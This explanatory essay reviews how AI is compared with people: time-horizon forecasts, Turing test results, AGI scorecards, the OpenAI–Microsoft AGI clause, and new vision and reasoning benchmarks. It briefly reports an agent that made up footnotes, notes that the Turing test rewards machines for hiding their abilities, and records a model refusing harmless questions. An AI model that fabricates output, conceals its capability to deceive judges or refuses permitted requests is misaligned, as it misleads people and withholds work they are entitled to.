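In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tested agents more informally by giving them three tasks from his own job. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that, after two rounds of feedback, he would rather have started again. An agent asked to copy a finished article onto a newsletter site moved the main text but made up the footnotes. Those models are now old, and one person's impressions can't replace a benchmark. Still, Epoch AI notes that the last task was the dullest of the three for a person, and that horizons for tasks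 that require a model to see and operate a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures.

When AI takes over one task, the person usually moves to another. Epoch AI prepares its podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the interviewer's ability to ask good follow-ups would become the limit on quality. These limits are hard to list before reaching them, so predictions that a job will disappear once AI can do its most visible task tend to be too early.

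People who still use time horizons to predict automation have good answers to critics. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Extrapolation has also been more accurate than cautious forecasting, at least recently. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes software forecasts that its author, a METR researcher, made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and found much too conservative within weeks.

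A lower time horizon on real work may also mean only a delay. Suppose the horizon on real work is a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks, and both double every 3.6 months. The real-work horizon would then reach 27 hours, today's horizon on METR's tasks, after log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about a year. If it were a hundredth, this would take about two years. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from very different starting levels.

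All of this depends on the growth rates staying similar. If the horizon for real work doubled only every seven months, the factor of 10 would take almost two years to make up, and by then METR's figure would be far ahead again. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can easily train models on such tasks. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Human time may not even be the right scale in some domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which the time people needed poorly predicted whether AI would succeed.

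A model doesn't have to be reliable to change a job, however, if someone can check its work quickly. On the simple curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes a ten-hour task 73% of the time. If checking takes one hour and a person redoes the failures from scratch, that person spends an average of 1 + 0.27 × 10, or 3.7 hours, instead of ten. If checking takes eight hours, the average rises to 10.7 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the model. The same success rate could therefore save a programmer a lot of time, since tests catch most errors in minutes, but be useless to someone who has to redo an analysis to trust it.

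## Scorecards that claim to cover every domain

METR's tasks are mostly about software, while GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover only paid work done on a computer. Other researchers have tried to cover everything the human mind can do. Some use a single test that could include questions on any subject, and others use a scorecard that combines tests of many abilities.

### The Turing test

The computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed the first such test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell. In Turing's sample questions, the judge asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, so weakness in any field that can be tested through text could expose the machine.

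In 2025, Jones and Bergen of UC San Diego reported the first clear pass in this three-way form. Their judges had five minutes to chat with a person and a model. The university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. Without that instruction, judges picked it only 36% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

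If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, the machine would win half of its games. This one won 73%, so the judges must have noticed some difference but misread it as a sign that the machine was the human.

More time seems to help judges. In a second experiment, with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game, GPT-5 won 59.3% of games, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites a small study with no time limit, in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. Judges who guessed would do that well about 1% of the time. The studies also used different models, so time may not explain the whole difference.

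A machine's passing the Turing test "barely made the news", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people change their definition of real intelligence whenever a machine meets it. That may partly explain the muted reaction, but there were also good reasons not to treat the result as decisive. A judge can't explore many subjects in five minutes. The test also rewards a machine for hiding its abilities, since instantly solving a hard integral would give it away.

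A pass may also reflect the judges' limits. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of short written answers to questions about characters in a story, with one answer from a person and the other from a model. People's sensitivity score, where zero means guessing, was 0.77 when they were asked to pick out GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when they were asked to pick out the person's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when it acted as the judge. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors identified the author correctly 92.5% of the time, so people missed most of the evidence in the answers about who had written them. Results may differ in live conversation, but fooling human judges does not necessarily show that a model has matched human performance.

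### Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities

A scorecard lists abilities in advance and tests each one, whereas even a fair pass of the Turing test doesn't record which abilities the judge tested.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its scorecard covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests together when people who do well on one tend to do well on the others.

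| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
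| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Nearly two-thirds of the 30-point gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. In August 2026, their website still listed scores for only these two models, although OpenAI had released several stronger ones since GPT-5.

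The scorecard is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it less vulnerable to contamination and saturation than most benchmarks, but two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested ability, not simply someone with a college degree, so it is also not a human baseline in the usual sense. Many graduates would lose points on the calculus questions. Burnell and colleagues, who proposed Google DeepMind's alternative, criticize earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

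The ten abilities also don't cover all of the theory they came from. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and the scorecard leaves out six, including smell, touch and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably wanted to measure the mind rather than the body, but this means a score of 100% would not show that an AI could do a plumber's job.

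### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also chose ten headings, but many are different. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

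The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics has no heading of its own. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

To use the framework, researchers would give the same wide range of private tasks to an AI system and to a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An independent group would check the tasks and the results. For each of ten faculties, the researchers would report the percentage of people the system beats, without combining the ten figures into a total. Burnell and colleagues illustrated this with invented systems and did not score any real ones. They found few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

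One example profile is a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. Few adults could match it. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would be above the median in all ten. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which raises the share who would qualify. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be 1/(10 + 1), or about 9%. A longer list makes the standard harder to meet. With twenty faculties and the same correlations, the share would fall to 1/21, or about 5%.

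The two teams also disagree about what should count as part of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call some common aids "capability contortions", such as loading a long record into the text a model reads at once to make up for its inability to store memories. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use, though they concede this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. A model that keeps written notes between sessions could therefore earn little credit for memory on Hendrycks's scorecard and a lot on Burnell's. ARC Prize and OpenAI had a similar dispute over the harness for ARC-AGI-3.

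### Levels and lists of feats

An earlier proposal from Google DeepMind, *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), rated AI systems by how well they perform and, separately, by whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
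| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Deep Blue was a narrow system at level 4. A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, so it can still have some weaknesses. The chatbots of 2023 were general systems at level 1, because they were competent at some tasks, such as short essays, but not at most.

Separating generality from performance helps explain why experts disagree about whether AGI already exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that AI became general once it mastered language, because people could then ask it to do almost anything. On this view, AGI doesn't have to perform especially well. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should be able to learn from far less text, which is closer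 to ARC Prize's emphasis on efficient learning.

Metaculus has a question about when the first general AI will arrive, and defines it by a list of feats. One unified system must be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text
- put together a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, when given suitable robotic equipment and ordinary instructions
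- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and average at least 90%
- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems, at the level of a job interview, on the first attempt

Fixing the feats in advance prevents anyone from moving the standard after seeing the results. But the list is an odd mixture of mental and physical tasks. A language model could meet the exam and programming requirements years before any robot assembles the car, and the date of "general AI" would then depend on progress in robotics.

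The list also requires more than human-level performance. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores from published benchmarks, reports MMLU scores of 34.5% for online crowd workers and 89.8% for specialists. The exam's creators estimated the second figure. If their estimate is right, even specialists would narrowly miss the required average of 90%.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a less strict test made up of ten very different tasks. They would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A system could fail two tasks completely and still pass.

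### Two ways to put different tests on one scale

A list of feats shows only whether AI can do each one. To measure how far AI is from different groups of people, researchers need a common scale, because a score of 60% means more on a hard exam than on an easy one.

#### One common ability

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed a method that is closely related to Epoch's index of AI capabilities. They give each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. A third number, a, describes how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. The expected score is

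1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores. This makes it possible to compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models.

| Group or model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
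| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

On a benchmark with D = 2.54 and a = 1, the domain expert would score 50%, the average human 12% and the top performer 88%.

The method assumes that a single ability explains performance on every test, for both people and AI, and therefore that the same tests are hard for both. Kelly and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The Policy Lab had the same problem. When it used all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked above the domain experts, because ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests that are hard for AI, such as SimpleBench, while experts had mostly taken science exams. The Lab removed eight benchmarks to get a sensible order. Most of what it removed was material on which people do best compared with AI, so the remaining scale can compare people and AI only on technical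 and scientific tests.

There are also very few human scores, only two to four for most groups. The "top performer" estimate rests on one leading player on a geography test and one mathematician with three Olympiad gold medals. The skilled generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, which reflects how the benchmark's designers selected the questions. The Lab forecasts that AI will reach the top performers' level in October 2027, but scores from two more people could change that date considerably.

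#### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues start with individual questions and ask what share of the world's population could answer each one. If that share is p, the question's level is

L = −log_B(p).

With B = 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. Romero and colleagues rate questions separately on 18 kinds of demand, including reasoning and knowledge, and adjust B for each so that the levels are comparable. This avoids assuming a single ability, so an AI could be at level 4 for knowledge and level 2 for reasoning. They found that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other areas.

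But nobody has tested a representative sample of the whole world. Romero and colleagues start with published results, many of them from international tests of schoolchildren. They give a language model a description of the people who took each test and ask it to estimate how people worldwide would do, taking account of age, schooling, health and language. In an invented example, 60% of the students in a study answer a question correctly, and the model estimates that 35% of all people would. With B = 10, the question's level is 0.46.

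The approach therefore assumes that a language model can accurately fill in missing data about human populations. Romero and colleagues checked this by having the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version made only small errors. This is encouraging, but the check covers only populations for which results exist. The hardest levels are especially uncertain because a sample of a few thousand people will usually contain nobody at Level 5, which would mean one person in 100,000. The questions were also limited to text, so the scale can't show the weaknesses in vision that Kelly and colleagues found.

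The result also depends on which population sets the human level. The world's population includes young children and people who never went to school, so its average is easier to beat than that of the educated adults Burnell and colleagues use. With the same answers, a system could score above human level on the world scale and below it on the educated-adult scale.

### How the combining rule decides the verdict

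People who agree on the tests and the people to compare against could still disagree about how to combine the scores. Suppose an AI scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its mean score is 90 and its minimum is 0. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, usually falls between the minimum and the mean, but a single zero makes it zero.

| Scores in ten domains | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
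|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| All ten at 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The system with scores of 85 ranks last of the three by the mean but first by either of the other rules. GPT-5's real profile also scores very differently depending on the rule, with a mean of 57% and a minimum of 0%.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the mean because it rewards breadth and makes progress easy to follow. They also warn that it can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the full profile beside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that the mean overstates the competence of any system that almost entirely lacks an essential ability.

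The disagreement about what counts as AGI is smaller than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues measure progress by an average score, but they require 100% for AGI. Since no individual score can exceed 100%, a system must reach 100% on every one to qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses the same standard, which excludes uneven systems.

Scorecards can also weight domains unequally. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to four cognitive domains and the other half to a fifth, sensing and movement. An AI with no body but perfect scores in the four cognitive domains would get 50%, compared with 80% if all five domains counted equally.

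| Proposal | Rule | Nine domains at 100, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mean for progress, 100% for AGI | 90%, but not AGI |
| Burnell and colleagues | Profile with no total | A serious weakness in one faculty |
| Morris and colleagues | Most tasks | Passes |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Passes, if each domain is one task |
| Metaculus | Every feat on the list | Fails, if any feat needs the tenth domain |

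The best argument for the minimum is that many jobs need several abilities at once. An assistant that forgets every conversation can't manage a project for a year, however well it reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power.

But the minimum gives absurd results when applied to people. Musser points out that people who lose the ability to use language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. They would score near zero by the minimum, but it would be wrong to conclude they have no general intelligence. The minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. If a system's true score is 80 in all ten domains, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, its lowest measured score will be about 72 on average.

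A sensible rule for combining scores therefore depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The mean is adequate for tracking progress from year to year if it is reported with the profile of scores. An employer who wants to leave an AI in sole charge of a job needs the minimum score across the abilities the job requires. Neither rule can settle all three claims about "all domains", because those claims differ in how much unevenness they allow.

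### The panel that would have verified AGI

For several years, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave this question large financial consequences. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which allows some weaknesses, as the levels of Morris and colleagues do. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft, so the companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived.

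*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause's terms changed. According to a 2024 press report, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is not a measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

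On October 28, 2025, the companies announced a new agreement. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) lists what depended on it:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
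- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service's exclusive right to offer access to the models, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to use the models and products would continue through 2032 in any case, including models developed after AGI.

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. An independent panel was a sensible answer to that conflict of interest, but the announcement did not say who would serve on it or what test they would use. Scientific American asked how such a group would decide. Experts who averaged across abilities and experts who required every ability could have reached opposite verdicts from the same evidence. GPT-5 scored only 57% on the scorecard that Hendrycks and colleagues published that month, while Agüera y Arcas had been arguing since 2023 that AGI was already here.

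The panel's role did not last long. In February 2026 the companies said their definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged, but in April they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". It did not mention AGI or the panel in the announcement. Willison concluded that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

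Just over four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society noted that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026).

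A reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a guiding idea for the company's mission, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, whose approval would have ended the revenue share, but by September 2026 Brockman could announce AGI without anyone having to verify it.

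## Where people still lead in December 2026

AI has overtaken people on many benchmarks, but people still lead in a few areas. Professional forecasters are ahead by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Freelancers have a much larger lead on long projects, although the best agent's share of acceptable work rose from 2.5% to 21.25% in about a year, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's leaderboard site. The other main areas where people may still lead are very simple questions, intuitive judgments about images, and physical skill.

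### Humanity's First Exam: the same simple question sixteen times

Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam on November 24, 2026, alongside a hackathon (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). One of the exam's 544 questions shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. People typically needed about a minute per question.

Kelly and colleagues started from AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions testing the same skills. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if the failure had "shock value", meaning that it would look absurd from an otherwise capable system. They then turned each question into a family of variants by changing names, layout or the order of clauses. Finally, they removed families with ambiguous questions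 or wrong answers, and those that too few people could solve. This left 136 of 315 families, with four questions in each.

The exam therefore measures how models do on questions chosen to expose their weaknesses, not on everyday requests. Humanity's Last Exam has the same limitation. But 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the questions were finished, so the researchers could not have used those models' failures to choose the questions.

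To measure reliability, the researchers have each model answer every question six times. If it gets c of the six right, its score on that question is the chance that four of its answers, picked at random, are all correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Six correct answers give a score of 1, five give 1/3, four give 1/15, and fewer give zero. Multiplying the scores of the four questions gives the family's score. A model that makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a family therefore scores only 33% for that family, although it was right 96% of the time.

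The top five models get 96–98% right on a single attempt but score 80.5–92.4% on whole families. Much of this drop is arithmetic. Suppose a model always fails 2% of questions, scattered at random among the families, and always answers the rest correctly. It would get all four questions in a family right

0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

of the time. If it instead had a 2% chance of slipping on every attempt, independently of the others, it would get all sixteen answers right only 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, of the time.

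GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 92.4%, is close to the first case. It answers 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5% all four times. Nearly all of its lost credit comes from about eleven questions that it gets wrong every time, so its reliability score mostly reflects a few things it consistently can't do. Weaker models are more erratic. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost credit comes from questions that a model always fails and half from questions that it sometimes gets right.

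#### Would people pass the repeated test?

The people who scored 90.8% on the original questions attempted each one once, at their own pace, with pen and paper but no calculator. They saw none of the variants.

That score still limits how well these people could have done under the stricter rule. Nobody can get all sixteen answers right more often than they get the first one right, so they would have averaged at most 90.8%, slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. They would probably have scored much lower. If their mistakes were independent slips, they would have got all sixteen right only 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). To match the model, they would then need to be right on 99.5% of attempts.

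The model's score has a margin of error of 4.3 points, so people who never made a mistake on a repeated question might tie with it. But the people's score of 90.8% is inflated, because the researchers had removed the questions these same people found hardest. With those questions included, they scored 80.3%. Some of their mistakes resembled a chatbot's. For example, three of the four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

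Humanity's First Exam is therefore not a human-held benchmark if the reference group is individuals like these. Twelve of the 18 models beat 90.8% on single attempts, and the best model probably wins on repeated attempts too. A panel deciding by majority has a better claim to lead, though the researchers selected the original questions in a way that guaranteed it a perfect score.

The variants leave some doubt about even the panel's lead. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. The researchers had checked that its answer was clear, but no human raters attempted it, so it might be harder for people as well. Giving people the few dozen questions that models fail most often would be an inexpensive way to find out.

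If people still have an advantage on this exam, it is probably in vision, their best category. Models' visual mistakes are often small. In 40% of the cases the researchers examined, across all types of question, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. 16% of cases, including some of those, involved partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. But the weakness varies a lot between models. On families of visual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 90.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 62.4%.

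The shortfall is also shrinking quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scores 83.4% on the whole exam, so its successor has removed more than half of the remaining shortfall in under three months. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Some of the shortfall also comes from refusals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

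### Humanity's Sixth Sense: what a picture implies

People have a much clearer lead on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which Scale AI and the AI company Elorian released on October 8, 2026. It has 288 tasks about images and 234 about video clips. In each, the test-taker must work out something the scene implies but doesn't directly show.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives six example tasks. One shows a long shelf of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would, in the existing gaps. Another shows a striped flag and asks which way the wind is blowing. The answer is toward the camera, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all answered right to left every time. On each of the other five examples, the three models also gave the same wrong answer every time. Elorian presumably chose the examples for this reason, but models tend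 to fail in the same way across the whole benchmark. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same underlying reason.

The test-taker answers in free text, and an answer counts only if it meets every requirement in a list written by people. Claude Opus 5 grades the answers. Models from two other companies graded a sample of them and agreed with its grades more than 95% of the time. When the researchers removed the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so guessing earns a model few points.

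Twenty people answered under the same free-text conditions and scored 93.1%. The best model at launch, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

| Type of inference | People | GPT-6 Astra | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before, what comes next and why | 97.0% | 58.2% | 38.8 points |
| What fits, what is hidden, what someone else can see | 94.9% | 53.6% | 41.3 points |
| What people intend, believe or expect of each other | 89.1% | 46.1% | 43.0 points |
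| What pattern or consequence the scene implies | 89.2% | 55.6% | 33.6 points |
| **All tasks** | **93.1%** | **53.6%** | **39.5 points** |

With 522 tasks, chance could plausibly move the human score by about 2 points and the model's by about 4, so it can't explain a gap of nearly 40 points. The participants also knew more than they thought. Of the 63 tasks they said they were unsure about, they got 85.7% right.

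#### How much of the gap comes from the test?

The selection process favored people. Writers produced 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of reviewers kept only the 522 on which everyone agreed about the answer. This almost guaranteed a high human score, as it did for the games in ARC-AGI-3. People would do worse on the discarded tasks, many of which had no agreed answer.

The low AI score is harder to explain this way, because the reviewers judged tasks by human agreement and did not require models to fail them. They did reject any task that a close-up of the picture would settle. This probably removed some tasks that models would have found easier, but the benchmark was meant to test inference rather than eyesight.

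The choice of people matters most for the social questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* cautions that an inference isn't universal just because a demographically narrow group of annotators agrees on it. A commercial provider recruited the annotators, and the correct answer to a question about someone's feelings is whatever the reviewers agreed on. People from a different culture might score below 89.1% on these questions without being worse at understanding others. But cultural differences can't explain a similar gap on questions about whether a car fits between two parked ones.

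Models also received the videos under worse conditions than a person would. GPT-6 Astra received still frames, at most two per second and 500 per clip. For the longest clip, at 28 minutes, that is one frame every 3.4 seconds. Raising the limit from 10 frames to 500 improved the model's score on videos by 17.9 points. But the missing frames account for little of the overall gap, because people led by almost as much on single images (38.5 points) as on videos (40.8 points).

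Tools help more. In a test on 388 of the tasks, the researchers put models in harnesses that let them crop, enlarge and re-examine what they were shown. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, though its harness typically took 72 steps per task. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, reached 59.3%. The tools helped models notice details they had missed, but didn't help them judge depth. Models mistook objects that overlap in a picture for objects that line up in space 101 times with the tools and 102 times without them.

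Most of the lead therefore seems to reflect a real difference in ability, but how long it will last is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, scores 30.0%, so the gap between people and the company's best model fell from 63 points to under 40 in about two months. At that rate, it would close by the end of the year, but GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as GPT-6 Astra, scores only 31.2%, which suggests that the improvement was specific to Astra.

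The next advance was also small. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had taken first place on Scale Labs with 55.4%. Its margin of error is 4.2 points, so it may not be better than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which both did better than their predecessors on the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, were not yet in the top three. The human lead was about 38 points in October and could well be smaller in December.

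### Robots and physical skill

Neither exam requires a body. The scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues also leaves out physical coordination, so a system could get full marks without being able to make a bed.

Contests between robots and people are hard to interpret because they test a machine's body and its control software together. Drone racing largely avoids this problem because both sides can fly the same kind of aircraft. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. An equally good opponent would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so the result was good evidence that Swift raced at champion level but weak evidence that it was better than the champions. Swift also raced on only one track, which it had practiced in simulation.

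In 2024, a table tennis robot arm built by Google DeepMind played 29 people it had never faced and won 13 of the matches. It beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to all of the advanced ones. It could not serve, so the researchers had to change the rules. The inability to serve came from hardware, while the losses to advanced players could have come from hardware, software or both. The result is more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to what the best robots can do now.

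Household work and skilled trades are harder to turn into a contest. For a fair comparison, a robot and a paid cleaner would have to work in the same unfamiliar house, with the same instructions and time limit, while an independent judge counted what each broke. A promotional video isn't a substitute, because it may show the best of many attempts or a robot that someone is steering remotely. People probably still have a large lead at jobs such as plumbing, where every building is different and a mistake can cause a flood. But that judgment is based on how difficult the work is, and it doesn't give a figure to track from year to year.

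Remote control could help show whether a robot fails because of its hardware or the AI controlling it. If a skilled person using only the robot's cameras and hands can load a dishwasher and the AI can't, the AI is the weak part. If the person can't do it either, the problem may be the robot's body. This test applies one of Firestone's proposals for fair comparisons, which is to give people the machine's limitations.

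### The RoboCup final of 2050

Robot soccer is the only candidate with a final contest that its organizers announced decades in advance. RoboCup, an international robotics competition, held its first tournament in 1997, the year Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. Its founders wanted a successor to chess as a challenge for AI. Their goal is for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the reigning World Cup champions under official rules by the middle of the century.

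RoboCup's goal specifies nearly everything that a claim of human-level performance needs. The task is a soccer match, the reference group is the best team in the world, and the official rules define the scoring and most of the conditions. The deadline, usually given as 2050, is a target and not a forecast, so it can't be used to judge how far behind robots are. RoboCup's yearly results don't help much with that either, because robots mostly play against other robots.

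A single match would be weak evidence about which team is better, because soccer has so few goals. If two equally good teams scored at random, averaging 1.3 goals each per match, each would win about 37% of the time and 26% of matches would be draws. If the robots were clearly weaker, averaging 1.0 goals to the champions' 1.6, they would still win about 24% of the time. A series of matches would be much more convincing, as it was in chess.

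The word "humanoid" also doesn't specify how fast, heavy or strong the robots may be. The laws of soccer don't limit players' speed or weight, because human bodies already do. Robots that could run twice as fast as any person might win with poor passing and no tactics, and the result would reflect their motors more than their intelligence. Few human players would agree to share a field with robots that could break their legs in a collision. The organizers will therefore need to limit the robots' weight, speed and strength, and the match will mostly test skill if those limits are close to human levels.

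## What the cases share, and what a last human-held benchmark would mean

The table lists the main comparisons. The "last clear human lead" is the last result in people's favor that few observers disputed, a looser standard than statistical significance.

| Case | Who represented people | Conditions | Last clear human lead | Lead lost | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | World champion | Six games | 1996 | 1997, beyond doubt by 2006 | Too few games; IBM kept the logs |
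| Go | Top professionals | Three to five games | Before 2016 | 2016–2017 | An amateur later beat a stronger program |
| AtCoder heuristic final | About a dozen finalists | One problem, ten hours in 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | One problem per contest |
| SimpleBench | Nine people | A sample of the questions | 2024 | Unclear | Too few people |
| FrontierMath | Eight teams | 23 problems in 4.5 hours | Never established | By 2026 | Average team or all teams pooled |
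| Humanity's Last Exam | Nobody measured | None set for people | Unknown | Unknown | Wrong answers in the key |
| GDPval | One professional per task | Work taking about seven hours | Before autumn 2025 | By December 2025 | Ties count for the AI |
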